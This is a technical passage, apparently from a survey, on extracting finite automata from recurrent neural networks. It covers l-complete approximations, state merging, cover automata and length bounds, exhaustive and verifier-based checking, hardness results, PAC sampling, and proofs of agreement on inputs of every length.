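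The approximation allows every sequence this game can produce. It includes every real sequence of the system, since each is a chain of its own dominoes. It may also include sequences that join pieces of different runs. Longer dominoes must overlap in more symbols, which rules out some of these false joins, so a larger l gives an over-approximation that is at least as tight.

In the game for the counter example network, each symbol on a domino records an input letter and the network's answer after reading it. For l = 2, one domino is "a, reject; a, reject; a, accept", because the network gives these answers on the last three letters of bbbaaa. The game can also begin with two rejected a's, and this domino then fits. The approximation therefore allows aaa to be accepted, although the network rejects it. With l = 3, the domino for the first three a's still contains a blank, so it can only come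 from the start of an input. The approximation then gives the right answer for aaa, and the first error occurs at aaaa.

In general, the approximation is correct on this network up to length l and wrong on a^(l+1). For l = 10, the approximation has more than 2,000 states before merging. Ten rounds of splitting produced 20 cells and gave correct answers up to length 19.

For some regular languages, no l is large enough. Suppose a network starts at 0, adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, modulo 4, and accepts when the remainder is 0. After the prefix a, repeating ab makes the remainder alternate between 2 and 1. After the prefix aa, it alternates between 3 and 2. The network rejects throughout the repetitions in both cases, so after enough of them the last l letters and answers are the same. If the next letter is b, however, the network accepts only after the first prefix. Splitting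 by continuations gives the exact four-state automaton in two rounds.

When a network's hidden state depends little on older input, the last few symbols describe that state well. Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, prove that small weights and a squashing activation function make the update a contraction, meaning that reading the same symbol always brings two hidden states closer by at least a fixed factor. A definite memory machine is an automaton whose state depends only on a fixed number of recent symbols.

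For such networks, cell width and memory length are closely linked. Suppose the hidden number lies between −1 and 1, and reading the same symbol at least halves the distance between any two hidden numbers. After the same eight symbols, any two hidden numbers are at most 2/2⁸ ≈ 0.008 apart. The last eight symbols therefore determine the hidden number to within 0.01, although two such numbers may still lie on opposite sides of a cell boundary.

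Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found this link in networks with small initial weights, where the clusters present before training correspond to recent input symbols. Their extracted models use more past symbols in some contexts than in others. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems*, a 2022 paper, instead lengthens the memory equally for all sequences. The 2024 follow-up, whose title adds "via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric", lengthens it for one sequence at a time and keeps the extension that changes the model most.

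The example counter network is not a contraction. Reading *a* moves the states for counts 1 and 2 closer together, from 1/6 apart to 1/12, but reading *b* moves them to 1/2 apart. The maps in Blair and Pollack's trained networks were generally not contractions either.

### Comparing recent symbols with a partition

Schmuck and colleagues compare the l-complete approximation with the automaton produced by l rounds of splitting. In their setting, both methods record only the system's outputs, and a state may have several possible successors. They describe each cell by the set of output sequences that can occur over the next l steps.

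Schmuck and colleagues prove that the partition allows no output sequence that the l-complete approximation forbids, so it is at least as tight when only output sequences are compared. They also compare the two methods by simulation, which is stricter. One system simulates another if it can match each of the other's steps with the same output and keep doing so from the state it has reached. Under this comparison, neither method is tighter in general. The result also depends on whether the states of the l-complete approximation store the last l outputs or the next l, even though both versions produce the same sequences.

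One of their examples shows both outcomes. It is a machine with five states that outputs a number in each state. Two possible start states both output 1. One leads to a state that outputs 2, and the other to a state that outputs 4. Both of these lead to a state that outputs 3, from which the machine may go to either the 2 or the 4. For l = 2, the abstractions compare as follows:

- **Partition.** Two rounds of splitting separate all five states, so the result matches the machine exactly.
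- **Last two outputs.** After the initial 1, the stored outputs are a blank and a 1, and either 2 or 4 may follow. The real machine's start state has already decided which. This abstraction is looser than the partition.
- **Next two outputs.** The state that outputs 3 becomes two states, "3 then 2" and "3 then 4". The abstraction has to choose between them before the machine does, so it can't follow every step. It is tighter than the partition, but too tight to simulate the machine.

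The partition and the next-l version differ only in the names of their states if the system is future unique, meaning that each state allows only one sequence of l outputs, starting with the current one. The version that stores past outputs may still be looser. A weaker condition, domino consistency, is enough for the partition to allow the same output sequences as the l-complete approximation. It requires that whenever a cell contains a sequence of l outputs, every domino that begins with that sequence is possible from some state in the cell.

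Future uniqueness is a strict condition for an acceptor. When the example counter network is at count 1, its next output is "accept" after b and "reject" after a, so the condition already fails for l = 2.

### Merging similar nodes of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, combine a finite set of strings with the network's hidden states. They first build a prefix tree, which has one node for each prefix of the strings, and record the network's answer and hidden state at each node. They merge two nodes if their answers are the same and the cosine similarity of their hidden states is above 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance. Merging creates loops, so the automaton can process strings longer than any in the set. A final minimization removes redundant states.

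The strings limit which transitions the method can observe, and κ determines which hidden states it treats as the same. If we build the tree for the example counter network from all strings of up to ten symbols and merge only identical hidden numbers, we get 21 states, for counts −10 to 10. The two end states have no outgoing transitions, so the automaton rejects any string that continues from them. Its first error is at length 20, where it rejects a¹⁰b¹⁰. If we also merge numbers up to 0.01 apart, counts 9 and 10 share a state, and so do −9 and −10. This gives the capped counter from −9 to 9, whose first error is at length 19. We have to compare hidden numbers by distance here because any two positive numbers have a cosine similarity of 1, so using cosine would merge all positive counts.

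Merrill and Tsilivis justify the cosine test for networks whose hidden units are almost saturated, meaning that their values are close to −1 or 1. Full saturation would leave finitely many hidden states. If d is the number of hidden units and ε bounds how far each normalized hidden state is from its saturated version, merged nodes have the same saturated state whenever

√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε).

With 100 units and κ = 0.01, the values they used, this requires ε to be below about 0.03. The guarantee applies to the saturated network, whose outputs may differ from those of the trained network.

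They tested the method on simple recurrent networks that had learned the seven Tomita languages from 100,000 strings of length 100 per language. The trees used 300 strings of length 10. On 1,000 test strings of up to 50 symbols, the extracted automata were 100% accurate for the first six languages. For the seventh, their accuracy averaged 99.6% and reached 100% in three of five runs. K-means with 20 clusters also succeeded on the first six but scored 57% on the seventh.

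The extracted automaton depended heavily on the tolerance κ. For repetitions of ab, κ = 0.5 merged too many states and left an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A very strict tolerance gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, and minimization reduced it to two states.

More training also made extraction easier. For the sixth language, the network was already fully accurate on the development strings after two passes through the data, but after 20 passes the method needed far fewer strings to find the correct automaton. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that continued training merges redundant hidden states. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* later derived conditions for this merging. These conditions require the prefixes to be long enough and to agree on every continuation in the training data. If the training strings have at most ten symbols, a prefix of eight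 can have continuations of at most two, so training compares prefixes in much the same way as similarity does with n = 10.

Slimi and colleagues extended state merging to real-valued inputs, which requires dividing the inputs into classes as well. If two input sequences pass through the same classes but get different answers, the classes are too coarse even to build the tree.

### Turning a cell width into a length bound

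Truncating the example counter network's hidden number to two decimals, with the first-point rule, gives the capped counter from −9 to 9. This counter is one of the four smallest cover automata for n = 18, so a cell width of 0.01 implies a length bound of 18.

This is because the first-point automaton is right up to length n if any two prefixes of at most n symbols that share a cell are similar. When the search replaces a prefix with the first one that reached the same cell, the replacement is no longer than the number of symbols read so far. The rest of the input therefore fits within the bound after either prefix, and the answer stays the same because the prefixes are similar. Cell 0.90 meets this condition for n = 18, because prefixes with counts 9 and 10 are similar.

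For other cell widths w, a bound follows from the gap of 1/(K(K+1)) between the hidden numbers for counts K − 1 and K. If this gap is at least w, no two counts from −K to K share a cell, and the automaton is correct on inputs up to at least length 2K. A width of 0.01 allows K = 9, which guarantees length 18. A width of 0.001 allows K = 31, which guarantees length 62, although truncating to three decimals gives 70 because of where the cell boundaries fall. For small w, the guaranteed bound is about 2/√w.

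How cells translate into a length bound depends on the transition rule. With the same two-decimal cells, rounding after every step gives an automaton that is correct only for inputs up to length 9.

It also depends on how the network scales its hidden number. Suppose a second network stores x/1000 instead of x and adjusts its update and readout to match. It gives the same answers as the first on every input, but all its hidden numbers lie between −0.001 and 0.001, so truncation to two decimals puts them in one cell. The extracted automaton then has only one state, which is accepting, and it is wrong on the string a. A cell width therefore implies no length bound unless we also know how far apart the network keeps the hidden states that the automaton must distinguish.

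For any network and any n, some cell width is small enough for the extracted automaton to match the network on all inputs of up to n symbols. These inputs reach finitely many hidden states, and cells smaller than the smallest distance between two different states put each state in its own cell. This condition can be stricter than necessary. For the counter example network and n = 18, it requires a width below 1/342, or about 0.003, although 0.01 is enough. Finding the smallest distance directly for a trained network means running it on every string of up to n symbols. In a chaotic network, the distances can shrink exponentially with n, as in Kolen's doubling example, and the required cell width shrinks with them.

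Translating in the other direction can also fail, because a cover automaton may not correspond to any division into intervals. The counter modulo 19 is also a smallest cover automaton for n = 18. The first-point rule could produce it only if counts 10 and −9 shared a cell. Their hidden numbers are about 0.91 and −0.9, so an interval containing both would also contain the hidden numbers of all the counts between them.

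## Checking agreement inside the length bound

A program can determine whether an automaton is a cover automaton for n by running both the automaton and the network on every string of at most n symbols. This check requires no assumption about how the network stores information, and a learning algorithm can use any mismatch as a counterexample.

### Running every string

Each string requires only one new update of the network. The hidden state after aab is one update away from the hidden state after aa, so a program can treat the strings as a tree and keep the hidden states along the current branch. The times below assume a small network that makes a million updates per second.

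| Alphabet | Strings checked | Number of strings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols | up to length 18 | 524,287 | half a second |
| 2 symbols | up to length 40 | about 2.2 trillion | 25 days |
| 2 symbols | up to length 60 | about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 73,000 years |
| 50,000 tokens | of length 4 | about 6 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 years |

The check is shorter if many strings lead to the same pair of hidden state and automaton state. Suppose a program compares the example counter network with the counter modulo 19, taking the strings in order of length. The first string to reach a given pair can be extended by at least as many symbols within the bound as any later one, so the program can skip every later string that reaches the same pair. Strings of length up to 18 reach only 37 pairs, one for each count from −18 to 18. In a trained network with many hidden units, two strings seldom lead to exactly the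 same vector, so skipping repeated pairs saves little work. Treating nearby vectors as equal would save more, but it would bring back the errors that cells introduce.

### Giving the question to a verifier

A neural-network verifier tries to prove a statement about a whole set of inputs at once. Many verifiers expect a feed-forward network, which has no loop. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) describes the usual conversion, called unrolling. Each time step becomes a layer, all layers share the same weights, and each one passes its hidden state to the next. To compare the network with an automaton at length n, we can then set up the query as follows:

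1. Unroll the network for n steps.
2. For each position, create one variable per symbol, and require exactly one of them to be 1 and the rest to be 0.
3. Create one variable per automaton state at each position, with constraints that make these variables follow the automaton's transitions.
4. Ask for values at which the network accepts and the automaton rejects, or the reverse.

Any solution is a counterexample. If the verifier proves that no solution exists for any length from 0 to n, the automaton is a cover automaton for n.

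Exact verifiers often handle networks of ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each ReLU at each time step gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and all the other constraints are linear. The query is then a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers accept. In the worst case, the solver's work doubles with every on-off variable. The counter example network divides by 1 − |x| in its update, so this encoding can only approximate it.

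Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, ran exact checks on a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units each, trained to land a simulated spacecraft. They checked whether the craft's tilt would be within a given angle after t steps, whatever the wind did. For t = 10, the network alone has 640 ReLUs across the unrolled steps, and the check took between 396 and 553 seconds. An earlier method that built the unrolled network explicitly needed more than two hours for five steps and exceeded the 10,000-second limit for six.

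Part of the speed comes from bound propagation, which computes a range for every hidden value from the ranges at the previous step. If a ReLU is always on or always off within its range, the solver no longer needs a variable for it. Without bound propagation, the same solver took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for ten steps.

Bound propagation alone is much faster, but the ranges it computes widen over time. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a small network whose output is always 0. The computed upper bound is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, because the method treats quantities that depend on the same input as if they could vary independently. For the spacecraft, bound propagation alone was enough for only the first two or three steps.

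In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) handled longer sequences with a narrower question. They asked whether a network's classification of one input sequence stays the same if every step moves by no more than a small limit, set between 0.005 and 0.1. Their simple recurrent networks had 16 to 128 units and read 8 to 45 steps, and their LSTMs had 4 to 32 units and read 1 to 7 steps. If the hidden units' ranges were too wide for a proof, the method split the range of one influential unit and handled the two parts separately.

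Splitting helped less as the sequences got longer. For networks with 64 tanh units that read each image in 8 steps, it produced a proof for 30 of 50 images that bound propagation had failed on. When the networks read each image in 32 steps, it produced a proof for only 4 of 50. A failed proof doesn't show that the classification changes.

Results of this kind don't carry over to agreement on strings. If a network receives the letter a as the vector (1, 0) and b as (0, 1), replacing one letter with the other moves the input by about 1.41, far outside the regions Lin and Hong checked.

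With two symbols, running every string is better than using an exact verifier at the lengths such verifiers reach. There are 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols, and the network can process them in a few thousandths of a second. Running the strings also tests the network's actual code, including its rounding, while the linear program describes the network in exact arithmetic. A verifier is more useful when the inputs are real numbers, as for the spacecraft, or when the alphabet is too large to enumerate, although a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would add 50,000 variables at every position.

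### Two hardness results

Marzouk and de la Higuera proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) that no method of checking agreement inside a length bound can be fast on every network. They compared probabilistic automata with language models, which are networks that give each string a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it.

One of their theorems concerns a ReLU network and a probabilistic automaton, and asks whether both give the same probability to every string of at most m symbols. This problem is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. The proof starts from a problem already known to be that hard, which is whether a given Turing machine halts on a given input within m steps. It turns this into a comparison over an alphabet with the single letter a:

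- The automaton has one state. At each step it stops or continues with probability 1/2 each, so the string of n a's has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.
- The network simulates one step of the Turing machine for each letter it reads and stores the machine's memory in its hidden numbers. One hidden unit stays at 0 until the machine halts.
- While that unit is 0, the network's probabilities equal the automaton's. Once the machine halts, they differ.

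The network and the automaton therefore agree up to length m exactly when the machine doesn't halt within m steps. Without the bound, the comparison is undecidable by the same construction.

This result has little bearing on a bound such as 18. A one-letter alphabet has only m + 1 strings up to length m, and running them all takes m steps of the network. The problem is hard because m is written in binary, so the number of steps can be exponential in the length of the problem statement. A bound of a billion, for example, needs only thirty binary digits. If m were written in unary, as a row of m marks, the number of steps would be proportional to the length of the statement, and the proof would no longer show that the problem is hard.

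*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) finds the same dependence in state space models, another family of sequence models with a hidden state. Deciding whether such a model accepts any string of at most n symbols is in NP if n is written in unary, because a program can check a guessed string quickly. If n is written in binary, the paper's upper bound is NEXPTIME, which allows exponential time for guessing and checking. This is a special case of checking agreement, because a model accepts some string exactly when it disagrees with the one-state automaton that rejects everything.

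Marzouk and de la Higuera's other theorem remains relevant for small bounds. It shows, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that deciding whether the network's probability and the automaton's differ by more than a given amount on any string up to a given length is NP-hard. A 3-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and k clauses, each of which is an "or" of three variables or their negations. The problem is to find values that satisfy all the clauses.

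A string of n bits can represent one assignment of values to n variables. The automaton picks a clause at random and reads the string to check whether it satisfies that clause. The result changes the probability of stopping at the end. The network ignores its input, so it gives all strings of the same length the same probability. For a string of n bits, the difference between the automaton's probability and the network's is proportional to the share of clauses the string satisfies. The difference is zero for shorter strings, and for longer strings it is smaller than for their first n bits.

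For example, suppose the formula is (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄), and a constant in the construction is set to 0.1. The string 0010 satisfies both clauses and gives a difference of about 0.0154. The string 0000 satisfies only the second clause and gives half that difference. Deciding whether any string reaches 0.0154 therefore means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

The length bound here is only n + 1, so stating it in unary would not make the problem easier. The problem is hard because any one of 2ⁿ strings could be the only solution. Lowering the precision wouldn't help either, because the network needs only two bits for each number. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that the argument extends to LSTMs and GRUs because the network doesn't use its hidden state.

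The same difficulty arises for acceptors. A recurrent network can track its position in the input, switch on a hidden unit for each clause of a Boolean formula once some bit satisfies that clause, and accept after n bits if all these units are on. Checking whether this network ever disagrees with the automaton that rejects everything means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. These are worst cases, and a trained network may be much easier to check.

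### Testing a random sample

When a full check takes too much computation, the usual substitute is to test a random sample of strings. Sampling needs no access to the hidden states, unlike the refinement method of Weiss and colleagues. The resulting guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC), depends on an allowed error ε, an allowed chance of failure δ, and the probability distribution D from which the test strings are drawn. An automaton is approximately correct if it and the network disagree on a string drawn from D with probability less than ε.

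Suppose an automaton is not approximately correct. Each test string then has a probability of at most 1 − ε of getting the same answer from both, so the probability that r independent strings all do is at most

(1 − ε)^r ≤ e^(−εr).

A learning algorithm such as L\* tests one automaton after another, and each test is another chance for a bad automaton to pass. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore follows Angluin in allowing the i-th test a failure chance of only δ/2^i. These chances add up to no more than δ, regardless of how many tests there are. Setting e^(−εr) equal to δ/2^i and solving for r gives the number of strings for the i-th test:

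r = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and i = 1, this is 100 × (2.996 + 0.693) = 368.9, so the first test needs 369 strings. The tenth needs 993. The formula doesn't depend on string length, alphabet size or network size, so 369 strings are also enough for the first test with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

However, the guarantee applies only to strings drawn from D. Suppose D gives equal probability to all 524,287 strings up to length 18. An error below 1% still allows up to 5,242 wrong answers. Only 1,023 of the strings have nine symbols or fewer, so the automaton could be wrong on every one of them and still be approximately correct. Ruling out any wrong string would require an ε of 1/524,287, and the first test would then need about 1.9 million strings, almost four times as many as a full check.

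The automaton can be wrong on every string that D never produces, and a sample can easily miss rare errors even at lengths that D covers. The capped counter from −9 to 9 gives the wrong answer on only four of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20: a¹⁰b¹⁰, a¹¹b⁹ and the same two strings with a and b exchanged. A test with 369 random strings of this length has about one chance in 700 of including any of them.

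Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, ran this test on trained LSTMs with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. One network had learned to accept strings that contain the digits 12345 in order, with letters scattered among them. The extracted automaton passed even though it wrongly returned to its initial state after a digit out of order instead of rejecting permanently, so a later 12345 could still lead it to accept. The pattern that exposes this mistake occurred in only 24 of 8,928 test strings, so the automaton was within the allowed error. In 200 further runs on the same network, 119 automata matched the intended language.

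Zuurmond also extracted automata from networks trained on two non-regular languages, palindromes and strings of n a's followed by n b's. Extraction stopped after 96 tests for the first language and 31 for the second, and the final tests used 6,954 and 2,449 strings respectively. The automata were mostly right on short strings but rejected most long ones, including those they should have accepted. Zuurmond attributes this to samples too small to contain a counterexample. Under uniform sampling, for instance, only one in 1,024 strings of length 20 is a palindrome, so the tests rarely catch an automaton that rejects every string of that length. With ε lowered to 0.0001 and δ to 0.01, the extraction did not finish within its five-minute limit.

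Choosing the strings more deliberately can expose errors that random sampling misses. Wang and colleagues tested networks at length 200, where there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ binary strings. They drew strings on which the network agreed with the correct DFA, then tried strings one edit away. One simple recurrent network, trained on Tomita's third language, had been reliable on short strings. At length 200, about 96% of the accepted strings they drew for it were one edit away from a string that the DFA accepts and the network rejects.

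### Bounded-L\*

If every test finds a counterexample, L\* keeps building larger automata. It must eventually stop if the network's language is regular, but otherwise it may not. Even when the language isn't regular, some automaton has error below ε for any fixed D. Strings beyond some length have total probability below ε under D, and the cut-off automaton for that length is wrong only on those strings. But that automaton may be far too large for L\* to reach.

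Mayr's variant of L\*, Bounded-L\*, limits the number of states and the length of the strings that the learner may ask about. It tests each automaton on a random sample, stops when one passes or the algorithm exceeds either limit, and returns the last automaton it built.

The learner doesn't ask about every string up to the limit on query length, so the automaton may be wrong on some of them. The limit is therefore not a length bound n in the sense of a cover automaton. An automaton that passes its test has the ordinary PAC guarantee. If the learner returns an automaton because it reached a limit, that automaton has failed its last test, but the number of disagreements in that test still provides some information.

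Suppose the last test found k disagreements among r strings. If the true probability of disagreement were above some value ε′, the chance of finding exactly k would be below C(r, k) e^(−ε′(r−k)), where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. Mayr sets this equal to δ and solves for the error that the automaton can still claim:

ε\* = (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k).

With 369 strings and δ = 0.05, one disagreement gives an ε\* of about 2.4%, and five give about 7.6%. The formula is quite conservative, since five out of 369 is 1.4%, and a standard 95% upper limit for that proportion would be about 2.8%.

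In one of Mayr's experiments, an LSTM had learned its task badly and disagreed on 43% of test strings with the DFA that had labeled its training data. Mayr ran Bounded-L\* on it 20 times with ε = δ = 0.05 and a limit of ten states. The runs returned six different automata with 11 to 13 states, all over the limit because the algorithm checks the state count only after building an automaton. All six described what the network had learned rather than its intended task. They disagreed with the network on fewer than 5% of the strings in separate test samples, although their failed tests could not guarantee this.

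### What a proof about the automaton shows about the network

In the notation of Champarnaud and colleagues, with Σ^≤n for the set of all strings of at most n symbols, a cover automaton A of a network N satisfies

L(A) ∩ Σ^≤n = L(N) ∩ Σ^≤n.

Any statement about which strings up to length n are accepted therefore holds for the network exactly when it holds for the automaton, and it is usually much easier to check for the automaton. Suppose we want to check that no accepted string ends in ten b's. An eleven-state automaton can recognize strings with this ending by counting the b's at the end. Running it alongside the capped counter gives at most 11 × 19 = 209 pairs of states to search, instead of 524,287 strings.

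The capped counter has this property at every length, because ten b's in a row take it below 0 even from state 9. The network therefore has the property for inputs up to length 18, but not for all inputs, since it accepts a¹⁰b¹⁰.

A violation in the automaton is evidence of a violation in the network only if the violating string is within the length bound. For example, the counter network accepts only strings of even length. The capped counter violates this property by accepting a¹⁰b⁹, and the counter modulo 19 violates it by accepting a¹⁹. Both strings have 19 symbols, which exceeds the bound, so neither is evidence about the network.

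Some properties compare two strings, and they carry over from the automaton to the network only when both strings are within the length bound. For example, if the bound is 18 symbols and appending ab to an accepted string always gives another accepted string in the automaton, the same holds in the network for strings of up to 16 symbols, because ab adds two.

An automaton that has only passed a PAC test supports a weaker conclusion. If the automaton accepts no forbidden string, every forbidden string that the network accepts is a disagreement. So, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a string drawn from D is a forbidden string that the network accepts is less than ε.

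## Guarantees for inputs of every length

An automaton that passes a check on every string up to length n can still be wrong on infinitely many longer strings. No method can rule this out for all recurrent networks, so every guarantee that covers inputs of all lengths relies on some further fact about the network.

### Why no general test exists

Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can decide whether any given ReLU network matches a particular one-state automaton. They use the construction from their hardness proof for bounded lengths, without the bound. The construction also works for acceptors. The network simulates one step of a Turing machine each time it reads the letter "a", and accepts if the machine halts at that step. It therefore agrees with the one-state automaton that rejects every string exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide whether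 a machine halts for all machines and inputs.

The simulation follows a construction by Siegelmann and Sontag. It represents the machine's tape as two stacks of binary digits and stores each stack as one hidden number, written in base 4. The network pushes a digit d onto a stack stored as q by computing (q + d)/4, and removes a top digit d by computing 4q − d. Limiting the size of the network doesn't help much, because a single architecture with 886 hidden units can simulate any Turing machine, as *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) points out. But the construction needs exact arithmetic, because each push makes the stored number two bits longer.

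If the network and the automaton disagree on some string, running all strings in order of length will eventually find a disagreement, but no algorithm can confirm in general that they agree. No computable formula gives a length by which a disagreement must appear, because we could then settle the question by running every string up to that length. For any n, some machine halts at step n + 1, so agreement up to n alone does not guarantee agreement on longer strings.

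The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about individual networks. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan and colleagues (2021) trained networks to be both small and accurate on languages such as n a's followed by n b's. The resulting networks were simple enough that the researchers could prove several of them correct on every input. No finite automaton accepts the language of n a's followed by n b's, so a guarantee for all lengths doesn't always require a finite automaton.

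### A limit on the number of states

No amount of experimenting can identify a machine unless its number of states has a known upper limit. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a machine with two buttons and a light. In an hour of experiments, button 1 always turns the light on and button 0 always turns it off. A two-state machine would explain this, but so would a larger one that behaves differently only after four presses of button 1 in a row.

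With such a limit, a finite test is enough. Suppose the extracted automaton has m states and some automaton with at most N states matches the network exactly. If the extracted automaton agrees with the network on all strings of at most

m + N − 2

symbols, it agrees on every string. This is the lemma of Edward F. Moore used earlier to prove Karp's theorem, and Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, give a short proof. Put the states of both automata into one collection of m + N states and divide them into two groups, accepting and rejecting. Then split the groups by the answers on continuations of one symbol, then two, and so on. Each round adds at least one group until a round changes nothing, after which no later round can change anything. Since there can't be more groups than states, at most m + N − 2 rounds add a group. If any continuation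 separates the two initial states, one of at most m + N − 2 symbols does.

The bound can't be improved. To show this, Bordais and Neider compare an automaton that accepts only one string with another that accepts that string and longer ones at regular intervals. For example, a five-state automaton can accept only aaa, while an eight-state automaton accepts every string of a's whose length leaves remainder 3 when divided by 8. The shortest string on which they disagree is a¹¹, whose length equals the bound, 5 + 8 − 2 = 11.

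Finite precision gives a value for N, but a very large one. Ten hidden units with 8 bits each can take 2⁸⁰ different states, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. To prove by the length test that a 19-state automaton matches such a network, we would have to check every string of up to 2⁸⁰ + 17 symbols. At a million updates per second, reading one string of that length would take about 38 billion years. Finite precision therefore makes the question decidable, but the length test is impractical unless N is much smaller.

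N can be small when the network's design restricts its hidden states. In the networks that Zeng, Goodman and Smyth trained with rounding, each hidden unit passes on only 0.8 or 0.2. A network with four such units, and an initial state made of the same two values, has at most 16 hidden states. If a four-state automaton agrees with it on every string up to length 18, the two agree on every input. Agreement on those 524,287 strings therefore proves equivalence here, although the same strings couldn't distinguish the capped counter from the counter modulo 19.

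We can test faster if we can read the hidden states as well as the answers. The version of the counter example network that truncates its hidden number after every step has at most 181 states. Comparing it with a 19-state automaton by answers alone would require running all strings up to length 198, about 8 × 10⁵⁹ of them, while a search that records which network and automaton states occur together visits at most 19 × 181 = 3,439 pairs.

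### One successor for every cell

A partition that meets the three conditions for faithfulness given earlier guarantees a match, however many hidden states the network has. Blair and Pollack proved a version of this result for their automata M_i, which keep every possible transition between cells. If M_i is deterministic, it gives the network's answer on every input.

The proof is by induction on the number of symbols read. At the start, the automaton M_i is in the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state. Suppose that after some number of symbols it is in the cell that contains the network's current hidden state x. The next symbol moves the network from x to a new hidden state y, so M_i has a transition on that symbol from the cell of x to the cell of y. M_i is deterministic, so this is its only transition from the cell of x on that symbol, and it must move to the cell of y.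 When the string ends, M_i is therefore in the cell that contains the network's final hidden state. All hidden states in that cell have the same answer, so M_i and the network agree on the string.

For a trained network, the difficulty is showing that a symbol takes every hidden state in a cell into the same next cell. We can do this by computing a region that contains the cell's image, which is the set of all states the symbol takes it to. For example, suppose a network with one hidden number x has to accept the strings that contain no b. It starts at x = 0.9 and accepts if x is positive. The symbol a replaces x with tanh(2x), and b replaces it with tanh(2x − 4). One cell runs from 0.5 to 1 and another from −1 to −0.5. Both functions increase with x, so applying them to a cell's endpoints gives the endpoints of its image.

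| Symbol | Image of the cell from 0.5 to 1 | Image of the cell from −1 to −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a | between 0.76 and 0.97 | between −0.97 and −0.76 |
| b | between −1 and −0.96 | between −1 and −0.99 |

Each image lies inside a single cell. These four calculations prove that a two-state automaton matches the network on inputs of every length.

With several hidden units, we can bound each unit separately. Suppose a unit computes tanh(2x₁ − x₂), and in the cell x₁ ranges from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.5. The quantity inside the tanh is smallest at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5 and largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so it ranges from 0.5 to 2, and the unit's output lies between 0.46 and 0.97. Doing this for every unit gives a box that contains the image, although the box may also include points outside the image.

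This calculation covers one step at a time. When a verifier unrolls a network over many steps, the ranges it computes keep widening. Here, every calculation starts again from a cell of fixed size, so the widening doesn't build up. An automaton with four states and two symbols needs eight such checks, however long the inputs are.

The check can still fail for a partition that is faithful on the hidden states the network reaches. As *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* points out, finite strings reach only countably many of the uncountably many points in a region. The network may map a few unreached points in a corner of the cell outside the intended region. In that case we need smaller cells or tighter bounds.

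Sampled hidden states can't replace the bounds. Suppose another network, meant to accept exactly the strings without a b, starts at x = 1, multiplies x by 0.99 on each a, sets x to 0 on each b, and accepts if x is at least 0.5. On all strings of up to 18 symbols, every accepting hidden state lies between 0.83 and 1, and one more a leaves x above 0.82. Judging from this sample, reading an a seems to keep every state in the cell from 0.5 to 1 inside that cell. But it maps the whole cell to the range from 0.495 to 0.99, which extends below the boundary at 0.5. The network wrongly rejects a⁶⁹, where x first falls below 0.5.

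In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues studied this kind of gradual failure in networks with two recurrent units. They looked at automaton states with a loop, where reading a symbol should leave the state unchanged. In their experiments, a network that had learned such a loop correctly usually had an attractive fixed point for it, a hidden state that nearby hidden states approach as the symbol repeats. In networks that failed on long strings, a region of hidden states could represent the automaton state at first but gradually stop doing so as the symbol repeated. The first network above has an attractive fixed point for a at about 0.96. In the second, repeated a's always pull x down to 0.

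### Safety properties from an over-approximation

Proving that the network never accepts a certain kind of string (a safety property) doesn't require an automaton that matches the network exactly. An over-approximation, which accepts every string the network accepts and possibly others, can be enough. If it accepts no forbidden string, neither does the network, at any length.

In the counter network, for example, we could use three cells for the zero, positive and negative counts. Reading an a moves a zero count to the positive cell and keeps a positive count there. The automaton therefore rejects every nonempty string of a's, and so does the network. The positive cell has two successors on b, but that doesn't affect this property.

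A violation found in the automaton may not occur in the network. The 37-state NFA built from two-decimal cells accepts a¹⁰b⁹, which violates the property that all accepted strings have even length. We check this violation by running the network on the string, and the network rejects it. We could then split cell 0.90 to separate counts 9 and 10, but the NFA would still accept a¹³b¹², because counts 12 and 13 share a cell. No finite number of intervals can prove this property for the example counter network, because one interval would have to contain infinitely many consecutive counts, and the NFA could stay there for either an odd or an even number of steps.

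Cells of another shape prove the property easily. Let one cell contain only count 0, another all odd counts, and the third all other even counts. Every symbol switches the count between even and odd, so the automaton can be in the zero cell only after an even number of symbols. The network therefore accepts only strings of even length, even though no finite automaton matches it. The odd and even cells alternate infinitely often along the number line, so neither a grid nor k-means would produce them.

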